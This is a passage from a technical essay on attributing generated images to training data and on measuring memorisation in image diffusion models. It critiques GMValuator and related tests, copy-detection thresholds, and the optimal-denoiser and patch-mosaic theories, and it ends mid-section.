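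Combining similarity measures makes a score harder to interpret. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative AI Through Search-Based Data Influence Analysis* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2025) compares images by both raw pixels and embeddings from ResNet-50, an image classifier, but leaves measuring their separate contributions to future work. Until those contributions are measured, a high combined score could reflect matching colours, a matching subject or some of each.

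### Attribution by customization

For most generated images, nobody knows which training images influenced them, so there is no answer key for testing a measure. Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, created one by adding an influence themselves:

1. Choose an exemplar, either one ImageNet photograph of an object or a small set of pictures in one style.
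2. Fine-tune Stable Diffusion on the exemplar, which takes about six minutes, and tie it to a new placeholder word.
3. Use prompts containing that word to generate the object in new scenes and media, or new subjects in the style.
4. Mix the exemplars with a million pictures from LAION, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion, and check whether the right exemplar is among the ten nearest to each generated image.

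They made over 18,000 such models and more than 4 million images. The exemplar certainly influenced these images, though the earlier training data did too. The table gives the share of exemplars found in the top ten, averaged over four test sets for objects and four for styles. ALADIN is an older style descriptor.

| Embedding | Objects, original | Objects, tuned | Styles, original | Styles, tuned |
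|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 55% | 60% | 20% | 23% |
| CLIP | 34% | 46% | 20% | 28% |
| SSCD | 33% | 35% | 17% | 17% |
| ALADIN | 19% | 24% | 18% | 23% |

Random guessing would find about one exemplar in 100,000, so every embedding did far better than chance. DINO probably led on objects partly because it was trained on ImageNet, where the exemplars came from. Features from Stable Diffusion itself scored 28% on objects and 20% on styles, no better than DINO or CLIP. *DiffSim* (2024) also uses a diffusion model's features to compare styles.

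The "tuned" columns show the results after training on these known pairs. Wang and colleagues left each network unchanged and learned two linear maps on top of it, one for training images and one for generated images. Write $t_i$ for the mapped embedding of exemplar $i$ and $s_i$ for that of an image generated from it. The main part of the training loss is

$$\mathcal L_i=-\log\frac{\exp(t_i\cdot s_i)}{\sum_j\exp(t_i\cdot s_j)}-\log\frac{\exp(t_i\cdot s_i)}{\sum_j\exp(t_j\cdot s_i)}.$$

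The loss falls when an exemplar is closer to its own output than to the outputs of other exemplars, and when the output is closer to its own exemplar than to others. The other exemplars $j$ come from the same dataset. If they had come from LAION, the maps could have learned to tell ImageNet photographs from LAION pictures. The test still mixes the two datasets, so some of the success on objects may come from recognising ImageNet photographs.

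Wang and colleagues also converted the similarities into shares of influence. Each training image receives a share proportional to

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \exp((s-s_{\max})/\tau)-\lambda\bigr),$$

where $s$ is now its similarity to the output and $s_{\max}$ is the highest similarity in the collection. With $\tau=1$ and no threshold, the shares were almost equal across the million pictures. They therefore fitted $\tau$ and $\lambda$ to the known exemplars. GMValuator has no such step.

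#### Whether the tuning learned influence

A control experiment suggests that the tuned embeddings learned little about influence itself. Wang and colleagues used a captioning model to describe each real picture, then gave the caption to the original Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning it on the picture. The real picture therefore contributed only a description to the synthetic one. When they tuned the embeddings on these pairs of real and synthetic pictures, CLIP's score rose from 27.1% to 35.9%, compared with 36.3% for the same number of customized pairs. DINO's rose from 37.6% to 39.3%, compared with 40.6%. Nearly all of CLIP's gain and over half of DINO's thus came from learning to match photographs with synthetic pictures of similar things.

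The benchmark also becomes a weaker guide as the training set grows. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on sets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 unrelated photographs and tried to retrieve them. The tuned embeddings still helped in most cases. But with 1,000 photographs, which is far fewer than in an ordinary training set, an embedding's score on the original benchmark predicted its success less well.

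Somepalli and colleagues later tried the tuned embeddings on their painting test. Tuning reduced CLIP's success rate from 52.2% to 25.6% but hardly changed DINO's, which went from 44.0% to 45.5%. This test matches paintings with other paintings, not with generated images, so it measures how much style information the tuning preserved. When Stable Diffusion made pictures in the style of a named artist, tuned DINO retrieved that artist first for 11.6% of them, compared with 17.5% for a CSD network of similar size. Neither test shows which pictures influenced an output, but both give reason to doubt that tuning on exemplars produces a generally better measure.

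### Checking GMValuator by class

Yang and colleagues had no known influences to test against, so they assumed that the main contributors to a generated image should belong to its class. For each of 100 generated images per dataset, they counted how many of the 30 nearest training images were in the same class.

| Re-ranking | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP only) | 56.2% | 72.7% | 86.4% |
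| Pixel distance | 42.4% | 72.7% | 87.8% |
| LPIPS | 50.3% | 72.6% | 88.8% |
| DreamSim | 77.3% | 77.9% | 88.8% |

The measures hardly differ on digits, where images of the same class have similar shapes. On ImageNet, re-ranking by pixel distance or LPIPS gave worse results than CLIP alone. Both ranked images with similar colours or textures above images with the right subject.

Some of the CIFAR-10 results look wrong. The figures for pixel distance and for no re-ranking are identical to two decimal places at every $k$ and for all three generators. Either the re-ranking had no effect or someone copied the figures. VAE-TracIn, the gradient method, scores 6.28% at $k=30$, 3.77% at $k=50$ and 1.88% at $k=100$, although picking at random from ten equal classes would give 10%. All three scores correspond to about 1.9 matching images per list, as if no matches appeared after the thirtieth place.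 Yang and colleagues suggest that the VAE fitted the data poorly, but a fault in the computation seems more likely.

The larger problem is that an embedding that encodes class will pass this test whether or not the images it retrieves affected the model. A measure that picked 30 images at random from the roughly 1,200 in the right ImageNet class would score 100%, well above DreamSim, without identifying which of the 1,200 affected the model. Lighthouse photographs that the model never saw would also pass.

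A low score doesn't prove much either. In *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) deliberately generated unusual ImageNet pictures. Some clearly showed the right class but had nearest neighbours from other classes. The researchers attributed this to the embedding, which had few examples of such pictures to learn from. Images from another class can also contribute to what a model generates, as the photographer's foggy lighthouses might contribute to a foggy street. A measure that returned only images from the right class would have missed some of the most helpful training digits in Kong and Chaudhuri's results.

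### Checking attributes and noise

CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has labels for attributes such as hats and glasses. Yang and colleagues generated faces and checked whether the five nearest training images had the same attributes. With DreamSim, 97.8% agreed on hats, 99.2% on gender and 96.8% on glasses. With pixel distance, the figures were 90.9%, 63.6% and 95.0%.

The figures for hats are less impressive than they look, because only about one CelebA picture in twenty shows a hat. If hats are equally common in generated pictures, two pictures chosen at random will agree about 90% of the time, mostly because neither shows a hat. Pixel distance barely beat that rate. Agreement on gender is more informative, since random pairs agree only about half the time.

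For combined attributes, DreamSim scored 92.5% on glasses and gender, 89.5% on glasses and hats, and 65.3% on gender and hats. The last figure cannot come from the same test as the single-attribute scores, because if 97.8% of neighbours agree on hats and 99.2% on gender, at least 97% must agree on both. Yang and colleagues probably used only generated faces that had the attributes, which would remove the easy matches between people without hats. In that case, 65% is a better guide than 97.8% to how well the method matches hats. The other versions of GMValuator scored between 59% and 64%, so DreamSim's advantage was small.

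The noise check used the same digit training set as the timing comparison with IF4GAN, including its 100 noisy images. Yang and colleagues expected the noisy digits to rank low. GMValuator ranked all of them lower than IF4GAN did, and re-ranking improved the result further.

But a noisy digit looks unlike a clean one, so any reasonable similarity measure will rank it low if the generated digits are clean. The check shows that the method works as designed, and it could help someone find corrupted files. It doesn't show that the noisy digits had less effect on the model than other digits. The noisy digits made up less than 0.2% of the training set. If they had almost no effect, they belonged near zero, which is in the middle of IF4GAN's ranking because IF4GAN, unlike GMValuator, gives negative as well as positive values.

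### Comparing used and unused images

A more relevant check is whether images used in training receive higher values than comparable images that were left out. Yang and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 aeroplanes into two groups, trained a generator on one and computed values for both groups. The used images averaged 1.63 and the unused ones 0.32 with a GAN, compared with 0.37 and 0.03 with a diffusion model. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

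However, the two groups came from separate regions of a map of the embeddings, so the aeroplanes used for training already looked different from the unused ones. A generator trained on one kind of aeroplane will produce more of that kind, and its outputs will resemble any picture of that kind, whether or not the picture was used for training. A random split would be a better test, because the two groups would then look alike on average.

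Somepalli and colleagues came across a similar comparison by accident. They measured how closely pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 matched the styles of 96 artists. The illustrator Greg Rutkowski scored low, although version 1.4 had imitated him well. They later learned of a press report that version 2.1's training data excluded his work. The low style score is therefore consistent with the low contribution expected from him. But the two versions also use different networks to process prompts, so the score may have been low because the newer network failed to connect his name with his pictures.

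### Matching the measure to the question

The choice of measure should follow from what someone wants to know about the outputs:

- To find copies, use SSCD and look at the closest pairs. To judge whether a distance is unusually small, compare it with the distance from real images outside the training set to their nearest training images. Sehwag and colleagues did this with classifier embeddings. Their generated images were on average 0.42 from the nearest training image, while real held-out images were 0.29 away, so they saw no general sign of copying.
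- To find a particular object, such as one lighthouse among many, start with DINO.
- To find pictures of the same kind of subject, use CLIP.
- To compare overall appearance, including layout and pose, use DreamSim.
- To compare artistic style, use CSD. Somepalli and colleagues suggest that a similarity below 0.5 to an artist's average embedding indicates that the style is absent, and one above 0.8 that it is present. They based these thresholds on inspecting pictures for 96 artists. An untrained eye is a poor check on such results: in a survey of 30 people, participants were worse at matching paintings by artist than every embedding tested except SSCD.

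These measures can only shortlist training images that may have contributed, which one can then test by retraining the model without those images.

It is best to choose the measure before seeing who benefits from it. Computing the values with a second measure shows which rankings depend on the choice. Anyone who controls the training can add a stronger check by keeping a random half of the photographer's pictures out of the training set and scoring both halves. If the two halves receive the same values, the score reflects how much her work resembles the outputs, whether or not the model learned from it.

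## What the score shows about memorisation

A model that has memorised a training picture may reproduce all of it, reproduce part of it, or simply fit it much better than it would have without training on it. These three cases need different tests, and a high data value is poor evidence for any of them.

### Copying and counterfactual memorisation

Near-exact copying means that an output is almost identical to one training item. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) counted an output of Stable Diffusion as a copy if the root-mean-square difference between its pixel values and those of a training image was at most 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. The definition is strict enough to exclude a recognisable photograph of Barack Obama that Stable Diffusion produced,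 because even the nearest training image was more than 0.3 away.

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) looked for partial copying, where an object in the foreground or background of an output appears identically in a training image. They ignored small changes of the kind developers make to training pictures, such as flips. A harbour scene that is new except for the photographer's lighthouse would count as a partial copy.

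Counterfactual memorisation is a property of the model and does not require any particular output. van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, define it as the change in an item's log-probability when the item is left out of training:

$$M_i=\log P(x_i\mid D)-\log P(x_i\mid D\setminus\{i\})$$

Here $P$ is an average over models trained in the same way from different random starts. A score of 10 means that item $i$ is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable under models that trained on it as under models that didn't. One image of a handwritten digit had a log-probability of about −178 when left out of training and −97 when included. Other images of the same digit typically scored around −97, so the image was an extreme outlier only when it was left out.

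To avoid retraining once per item, van den Burg and Williams divided the training set into ten parts and trained ten models, each on all but one part. They repeated this ten times with new divisions. Each item was therefore included in training for 90 models and left out for 10, and they could use the same 100 models to score every item. The method requires a model that assigns probabilities to items, so it works with a VAE, which approximates them, but not with a GAN.

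Like other leave-one-out values, the score is near zero for a picture with many duplicates, even if the model reproduces that picture often. An item with a high score may also never appear among a user's 1,000 outputs. For celebrity faces, van den Burg and Williams found no strong correlation between the score and a nearest-neighbour measure, which checks whether generated images come closer to a training image than held-out images do. Many highly memorised pictures also looked ordinary, so people cannot pick them out by eye.

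### Why a copy barely shows in a data value

GMValuator divides a fixed amount of credit among the $k$ nearest items, with weights $\exp(-d)$. Suppose an output is an exact copy of one training picture, so that $d=0$, and its other neighbours are all at a distance of 0.5. The copied picture's share of the credit is

$$\frac{1}{1+(k-1)e^{-0.5}}.$$

| k | Share of the copied picture | Share if all neighbours were equally close |
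|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45% | 33% |
| 30 | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

Adding up the scores makes the copy even harder to find. With $k=30$ and a quality of 0.8 for every sample, one exact copy adds 0.043 to the copied picture's data value. A picture that appears in two other samples' lists of neighbours, no closer to the sample than the other 29 in each list, receives 0.053 and ranks higher.

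Duplicates remove the signal altogether. If the training set contains 30 versions of the copied picture, they fill the whole list and each scores 1/30, the same as 30 loosely similar pictures would. Deleting identical files beforehand does not fully prevent this, because crops and resized versions remain.

Anyone computing data values should therefore record each sample's nearest training item and the raw distance to it. The smallest distance between any output and any of the photographer's pictures is more informative about copying than her total value.

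### How small a distance counts as a copy

Nasr and colleagues searched Stable Diffusion 1.4 for copies using the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images. They generated 500 images per caption, 175 million in all. A model normally turns different starting noise into different pictures, so they looked for captions that gave at least 10 nearly identical images. Many pictures matched only because they shared a grey background. To exclude these, the researchers cut each image into 16 tiles and used the largest distance between corresponding tiles. They then compared the candidates with the training images and found 94 copies within the 0.15 threshold, and 15 more by eye, for a total of 109. Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, partly because the search started from the most duplicated images.

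A fixed threshold failed on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Even at 0.05, nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes. One output was 0.06 from its nearest training image but about as close to many other pictures of sky. Another was 0.07 from its nearest training image, while almost all the others were more than 0.2 away, and this one was a copy. Nasr and colleagues therefore used a relative distance between a generated image $\hat x$ and a training image $x$:

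$$\frac{d(\hat x,x)}{0.5\times\text{average distance from }x\text{ to its 50 nearest training images}}$$

With this measure they found copies of 1,280 different training images among about a million outputs from 16 models. An exact copy scores 0 however many neighbours the formula includes, so adding neighbours does not weaken the signal as it does in GMValuator. But if $x$ has 50 near-duplicates, the denominator is also close to zero and the ratio may not be small, so it is best to remove near-duplicates first.

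Subjects that vary little cause similar false matches. Somepalli and colleagues studied a diffusion model trained on ImageNet and found that its outputs matched training images most closely for theatre curtains, peacocks and bananas. The more alike a class's training images were, the more closely its outputs tended to resemble them, with a correlation of 0.6. The researchers looked through the closest pairs and found no exact copies. A similarity threshold for lighthouse pictures should therefore be set using other lighthouse pictures.

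### Comparing outputs with held-out images

The comparison with real held-out images that Sehwag and colleagues made can be turned into a statistical test. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, measured the distance from each generated image to its nearest training image, and did the same for each held-out image. If the model has learned the distribution perfectly without copying, a generated image should be farther away than a held-out one in about half of all pairs. With $m$ generated and $n$ held-out images, and $U$ pairs in which the generated image is farther, the test statistic is

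$$Z_U=\frac{U-mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}.$$

A value far below zero suggests copying. With 1,000 images of each kind, if the generated image is farther from the training set in 45% of pairs, $Z_U$ is about −3.9. Chance would rarely produce a value this low, but a model could produce it without copying any image exactly, if all its outputs were slightly too close to the training set.

A model may also copy some kinds of image and draw others badly, and the two can cancel out in the overall score. Meehan and colleagues therefore grouped the training images into clusters and calculated $Z_U$ for each. In a VAE trained on handwritten digits, one cluster scored −8.5 and another +3.3. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) points out that this can still miss copying in regions that do not match the clusters. Small held-out sets make the problem worse by limiting the number of clusters. With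 only 50 test images per ImageNet class, Meehan and colleagues could use at most three.

#### When closeness is not copying

Meehan and colleagues found that, for three ImageNet classes, images from BigGAN, a large GAN, were closer to the training set than held-out images were. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (Bai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) found the same for a BigGAN trained on CIFAR-10. Both teams treated this as a sign of memorisation, but there is another possible explanation.

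Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, tested a simulated model that had no access to the training set. It drew points from a ten-dimensional normal distribution with less spread than the real data. Its points gathered in the middle, where real points are dense, so they lay closer to the training points than held-out points did. The model's points were just as close to the held-out points, yet $Z_U$ was −9.8, a strong but false sign of copying. The same effect may explain part of the BigGAN result on ImageNet, because users often restrict BigGAN's starting noise to get better but less varied images. In the tests by Meehan and colleagues, the statistic stayed well below zero until they had almost removed that restriction.

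Majhi and Bagchi propose a test that avoids this error:

1. Take equal numbers of training and held-out images, preferably from a random split made before training.
2. Count the outputs that are very close to a training image, and subtract the number very close to a held-out image. "Very close" means within a quarter of the typical (median) distance between a real image and its nearest real neighbour.
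3. Pool the real images, shuffle the labels "training" and "held-out", and calculate the difference again. Repeat this 199 times.
4. Add 1 to the number of shuffles that gave a difference at least as large as the original, and divide by 200. This is the p-value.

If no shuffle matches the original difference, the p-value is 0.005. Points concentrated in the middle of the data no longer cause a false alarm, because they are close to both groups.

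The researchers tried the test on image generators whose copies they had counted directly. It detected all four that copied heavily and flagged none of the 24 that produced few or no copies. $Z_U$, with its usual threshold, flagged 10 of those 24. They also tried a looser measure, the share of outputs whose nearest real image is a training image. Even with shuffled labels, it flagged seven of the 24. Those seven models were biased towards their training images but did not reproduce them. GMValuator also counts nearest neighbours at any distance, so its values resemble the looser measure more than a count of copies.

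#### Setting a threshold for a detector

Held-out images can also show how often a copy detector gives false alarms. Dombrowski, Nützel and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDiffusion*, generated faces while steering the model away from a chosen person in the training set. They then checked whether each face matched anyone else in the set. They had set the detector's threshold so that about 5% of real, unseen faces would match someone. In the final test, 5.4% of unseen faces and 5.6% of generated faces matched someone. Without the rate for unseen faces, the rate for generated faces would look like evidence of copying. The detector could also find real matches. When the researchers made the model reconstruct training faces, 96.9% matched the right person.

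Models like Stable Diffusion usually have no random split to use. Majhi and Bagchi instead tested single images by generating pictures from their captions. The choice of comparison matters here too. A picture made from the caption "white lighthouse at dusk" will probably be closer to the photograph with that caption than to random photographs, whether or not the model memorised that photograph. Comparing with random images gave 596 false alarms for 2,365 images the model had not memorised.

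The better comparison is with other images the model has not memorised, each tested with pictures made from its own caption. With this method, Majhi and Bagchi confirmed memorisation for 36 of 61 images that a benchmark lists as memorised, while limiting the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. The photographer could use lighthouse pictures she never published, with captions in the same style. She should then run the closest pairs through a copy detector such as SSCD and look at them herself.

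### How often models copy, and when they start

Published copying rates depend heavily on the definition and the prompts. Somepalli and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the captions of 9,000 randomly chosen training images. About 170 of the outputs, or 1.88%, had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to a training image. They searched only 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data, so they probably missed many copies, but training captions may also trigger more copying than ordinary prompts do. Nasr and colleagues used a much stricter definition and found copies of only about 0.03% of the images they targeted, even though they chose heavily duplicated images and made 500 attempts for each.

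*Safer Prompts* (Reißinger, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Stable Diffusion 2 with 5,000 training captions. For 67 of them, or 1.3%, the output had a CLIP similarity above 0.85 to a training image. Some of these outputs may not be copies, because two pictures of the same subject can have very similar CLIP embeddings and the study had no held-out images for comparison.

These rates are for early versions of Stable Diffusion and may not apply to later models. According to *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), exact copying is much rarer in newer models trained on deduplicated data. Partial copying has been harder to remove. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) extracted training images from several models, including Stable Diffusion 2 and Midjourney v4. Some outputs were "template verbatims", which keep most of a training image but change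 part of it. Newer systems still produced these after their developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

The size of the training set makes a large difference. Majhi and Bagchi trained small diffusion models on parts of CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps and generated 500 images with each:

| Training images | Copies among 500 outputs | Different images copied |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 483 | 96 |
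| 200 | 401 | 128 |
| 500 | 103 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 |

Finding no copies among 500 outputs does not rule out occasional copying. A model that copies once in every 500 images on average would produce none in a sample that size more than a third of the time. The 16 CIFAR-10 models that Nasr and colleagues tested, each trained on 25,000 images, together produced about one newly copied image per 800 outputs.

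Longer training also leads to more copying. When Majhi and Bagchi trained a model on 1,000 images for three times as long, it made 24 copies instead of 2. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained larger models, with about half a billion parameters, on 2,048 to 16,384 images. The number of steps before copying began was roughly proportional to the number of training images, so each image had been used about the same number of times, on average, when copying started. By the end of training, the copying rate ranged from 1% for the largest set to 100% for the smaller ones. For the largest set, stopping just before copying began would have given the best FID and no detectable copies. The delay was also proportional to the size of the training set in a small diffusion model for text.

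Van den Burg and Williams's results are less reassuring about stopping early. In their VAEs, some items already had high memorisation scores before a gap opened between training and test loss, the usual sign of overtraining. The two findings are compatible, because the researchers studied different models and measured different things. A model may produce no copies and still fit some of its training images far better than if it had not been trained on them.

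### GMValuator's comparison of used and unused images

The aeroplane comparison is Yang and colleagues' most direct evidence that data values reflect training. Assuming the groups of used and unused images were equally large, the used images received about 84% of the credit with the GAN and 92% with the diffusion model. But because the groups came from separate regions of the embedding map, this gap could arise without any memorisation.

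A random split would remove this problem, and analysing it would take little computation. If GMValuator searches both groups together, the values do not depend on which images are labelled "used". One can therefore calculate them once, shuffle the labels many times, and count how often the difference between the group averages is at least as large as the real one. A significant result would show that the model's outputs resemble the particular images it trained on more than the unused ones. This could happen even if the model copied no images, as with the seven generators that Majhi and Bagchi flagged.

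### Copied fragments

Comparing whole images can miss a copied object. Suppose an output combines a car from one training picture with a tree from another. If the two training pictures have nothing in common and their embeddings are 1.2 apart, the output cannot be less than 0.6 from both, because of the triangle inequality:

$$d(\text{car picture},\text{tree picture})\le d(\text{output},\text{car picture})+d(\text{output},\text{tree picture})$$

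Somepalli and colleagues, who give this example, got around the problem by cutting each embedding into chunks that mostly describe different parts of the picture. They compared the chunks separately and kept the highest similarity. To test this and other methods, they pasted an object or background from one photograph into another and searched for the source. On a scale where 100 is perfect, SSCD scored 67, DINO with the chunked comparison scored 46, and CLIP scored 20. In a second test, a diffusion model generated a new scene around a square patch covering a fifth of an original photograph. SSCD and DINO both scored 96, and CLIP scored 9.

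CLIP's poor results matter for GMValuator because it uses CLIP embeddings to choose its shortlist. If a model copies only the lighthouse from one of the photographer's pictures, that picture may never reach the re-ranking stage, in which case a better distance measure at that stage would not help. Somepalli and colleagues found this kind of copying in Stable Diffusion. When they added the words "Canvas Wall Art Print" to prompts, about one output in five contained the same sofa from a training image.

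*Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a more direct method, which uses a segmentation program to separate each picture's foreground from its background and then compares the parts as well as the whole images. The paper also argues that the size of the copied area is a poor guide to harm, since a small copied artwork may matter far more than a common background that fills most of a picture. The photographer could likewise compare parts of images by cropping each of her pictures to the lighthouse and searching for it in crops of the outputs.

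## Why resemblance might indicate contribution

Near-exact copying is good evidence of contribution, but most outputs are not copies, so a method that credits their nearest neighbours needs another justification. Yang and colleagues offer a theorem about groups of images. A second argument, from the mathematics of diffusion models, leads to a formula much like GMValuator's.

### GMValuator's theorem

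Yang and colleagues assume that every image has a fixed list of yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it shows a lighthouse or fog. A labelling function $f$ gives the correct attributes of any image. The theorem compares two groups of $K$ training images:

- $T$ is the group that a valuation method picks out as the main contributors to the outputs $\hat X$.
- $S^*$ is the group of "real" contributors. If someone trained an ideal generator on these $K$ images alone, its outputs would match $\hat X$ more closely, attribute by attribute, than those from any other group of $K$.

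The theorem also involves a classifier $h$, trained on $S^*$ to predict attributes, and a loss $\mathcal L$ that measures its errors. It states that

$$\mathbb E_{x\in T}\,\mathcal L(f(x),h(x))-\mathbb E_{x\in S^*}\,\mathcal L(f(x),h(x))\;\le\; c\,\epsilon\,\bigl[W(T,\hat X)+W(S^*,\hat X)\bigr].$$

The left side is the extra error the classifier makes, on average, when it labels the chosen images instead of the real contributors. On the right, $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between two groups of images, the smallest average distance the members of one group must move to turn it into the other. The constants $c$ and $\epsilon$ limit how fast the loss and the labels can change. If $c=1$, $\epsilon=0.5$ and the two distances are 0.2 and 0.1, the extra error is at most 0.15.

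Yang and colleagues argue that $W(S^*,\hat X)$ is close to zero. Choosing images similar to the outputs also makes the other distance small, so they conclude that $T$ approximates $S^*$.

The problem is the claim that $W(S^*,\hat X)$ is close to zero. By definition, a generator trained on $S^*$ produces images like $\hat X$. The theorem requires the images in $S^*$ themselves to be like $\hat X$, which follows only if a generator's outputs resemble its training images. But the theorem should help to show whether contributors resemble outputs, so it can't assume that they do. The photographer's foggy lighthouses are a possible counterexample, because they could shape street scenes without resembling them.

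The conclusion doesn't follow even if both distances are small, because a classifier can make the same average error on two groups of lighthouse pictures that have no picture in common. The proof doesn't depend on $T$ coming from the training set, so the bound would be just as good for lighthouse pictures the model never saw.

The theorem also doesn't address what happens when an item is removed. It defines the real contributors by what $K$ images could achieve on their own, and several groups may do equally well. With $K=1$, the photographer's lighthouse image and her colleague's near-duplicate could each count as the real contributor, although removing either would change little. The weights $\exp(-d)$ for individual pairs of images don't follow from the theorem, and Yang and colleagues choose them separately.

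Yang and colleagues' proof also has technical problems. It follows one by Just and colleagues (2023) on valuing data for supervised learning. One step needs a limit on how much the classifier's predictions can change between two images, but the stated assumptions limit only the labelling function. Adding the missing assumption repairs this step. The proof's two terms then add up to twice the stated bound, because the last line drops a factor of 2. In the example above, the limit should be 0.30.

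The assumption about labels is harder to accept. If yes-or-no labels can change by at most $\epsilon$ per unit of distance between images, any two images with different labels must be at least $1/\epsilon$ apart. But in a series of photographs of slowly thickening fog, the label has to switch between two almost identical pictures.

### The best possible denoiser

The argument from diffusion models starts with their training task, which is to remove noise from training pictures. For a finite training set, one can calculate the best possible estimate of the clean picture exactly.

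Let the training pictures be $x_1,\dots,x_n$, each equally likely to be the source of a noisy picture $x_t$. The noise is normally distributed with variance $1-\bar\alpha_t$, so by Bayes' rule the probability that $x_t$ came from $x_i$ is

$$w_i(x_t)=\frac{\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{\lVert x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)}{\displaystyle\sum_{l=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{\lVert x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_l\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)}.$$

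If the network's estimate is $D$, its expected squared error is $\sum_i w_i\lVert D-x_i\rVert^2$. The derivative with respect to $D$ is $2\sum_i w_i(D-x_i)$. Setting it to zero, and using the fact that the weights add up to 1, gives

$$D^*(x_t)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(x_t)\,x_i.$$

The best estimate of the clean picture is a weighted average of all the training pictures. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) calls this average the optimal denoiser and notes that nothing else minimises the training objective. Most networks predict the noise instead of the clean picture, but either one can be calculated from the other.

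The weights, like GMValuator's shares, are a softmax, meaning that each is the exponential of minus a distance, divided by the sum of such exponentials. Here, though, the formula follows from the training objective. It gives every training item a weight, and its distance is the squared pixel distance from a noisy picture, divided by $2(1-\bar\alpha_t)$. This divisor sets a scale for the distances, which GMValuator's formula lacks.

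The table shows the effect of this scale for three training pictures whose squared distances from the noisy picture are 1, 2 and 4. In a real run the distances would also change, but the table holds them fixed.

| Noise variance | Distance² = 1 | Distance² = 2 | Distance² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 56.7% | 32.6% | 10.7% |
| 0.5 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | about 0% |

As the noise falls, nearly all the weight moves to the closest training picture. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes the resulting feedback. The closer the noisy picture is to a training picture, the more weight that training picture receives, and the next denoising step moves the noisy picture closer still, until the output is that training picture. For CIFAR-10, *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026)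 reports that the optimal path points to a single training picture within the first fifth of generation.

A model that reached the optimum could therefore only reproduce its training set. For such a model, resemblance would indicate contribution very well, because the model could not produce an image without having trained on that image or a duplicate of it. But the formula would then justify only a method of finding copies, and useful models also produce new images.

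They can do so because they don't reach the optimum. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) compared trained networks with the optimal denoiser and found that the networks differed from it substantially and in ways similar to one another. Anyone who argues from the formula to an ordinary model has to account for this difference.

### From whole pictures to patches

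Kamb and Ganguli trace the difference to two properties of convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. The first is locality, which means that the network's estimate for a pixel depends only on a limited neighbourhood around it. The second is translation symmetry, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, apart from edge effects, because the filters are the same everywhere.

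They then derived the best denoiser that has these properties. With translation symmetry alone, it could produce only shifted copies of training pictures. With locality alone, each part of an output could come from a different training picture, but only from the same position in that picture. With both, the estimate for pixel $\ell$ is a weighted average over small patches from anywhere in any training picture:

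$$D(x_t)_\ell=\sum_{u}w_u\,u_0,\qquad w_u\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_{t,\ell}-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,u\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right).$$

Here $x_{t,\ell}$ is the noisy patch centred on pixel $\ell$, $u$ runs over all training patches of the same size, and $u_0$ is the central pixel of $u$. The weights at each pixel again add up to 1.

The same feedback now works on each patch separately. Kamb and Ganguli prove that, if the process settles, every pixel of the finished image equals the central pixel of the closest training patch. They call the result a patch mosaic.

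Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 × 3 pixels. The optimal denoiser for whole pictures could generate only these two. The patch version can generate any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the 3 × 3 patch around it. Stripes two pixels wide satisfy this rule because six of the nine pixels in each patch share the centre pixel's colour, but a single black pixel on a white background does not. No stripes could appear without the black training picture, even though half the pixels in the striped output differ from it when the whole pictures are compared.

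The theory predicts individual outputs well for small convolutional networks. Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and the trained networks the same starting noise and compared their outputs. The median $r^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match, ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across two kinds of network and four sets of small images. However, they had to set the patch size by measuring the trained networks. The patch is large at the start of generation and less than about five pixels near the end, which helps explain why generated images often have the wrong number of some part. Both the formula and the networks produced trousers with three legs, because when the patch is that small, each part of the picture is generated without information about how many legs the other parts already contain.

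The fit is looser for networks with attention layers, which let distant parts of an image affect each other. For one such network trained on CIFAR-10, the median $r^2$ was 0.77 for the patch-based model and 0.48 for the optimal denoiser that uses whole pictures. Patches still explain more than whole pictures do, but they don't account for how the attention layers combine patches into a coherent object.

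#### Where locality comes from

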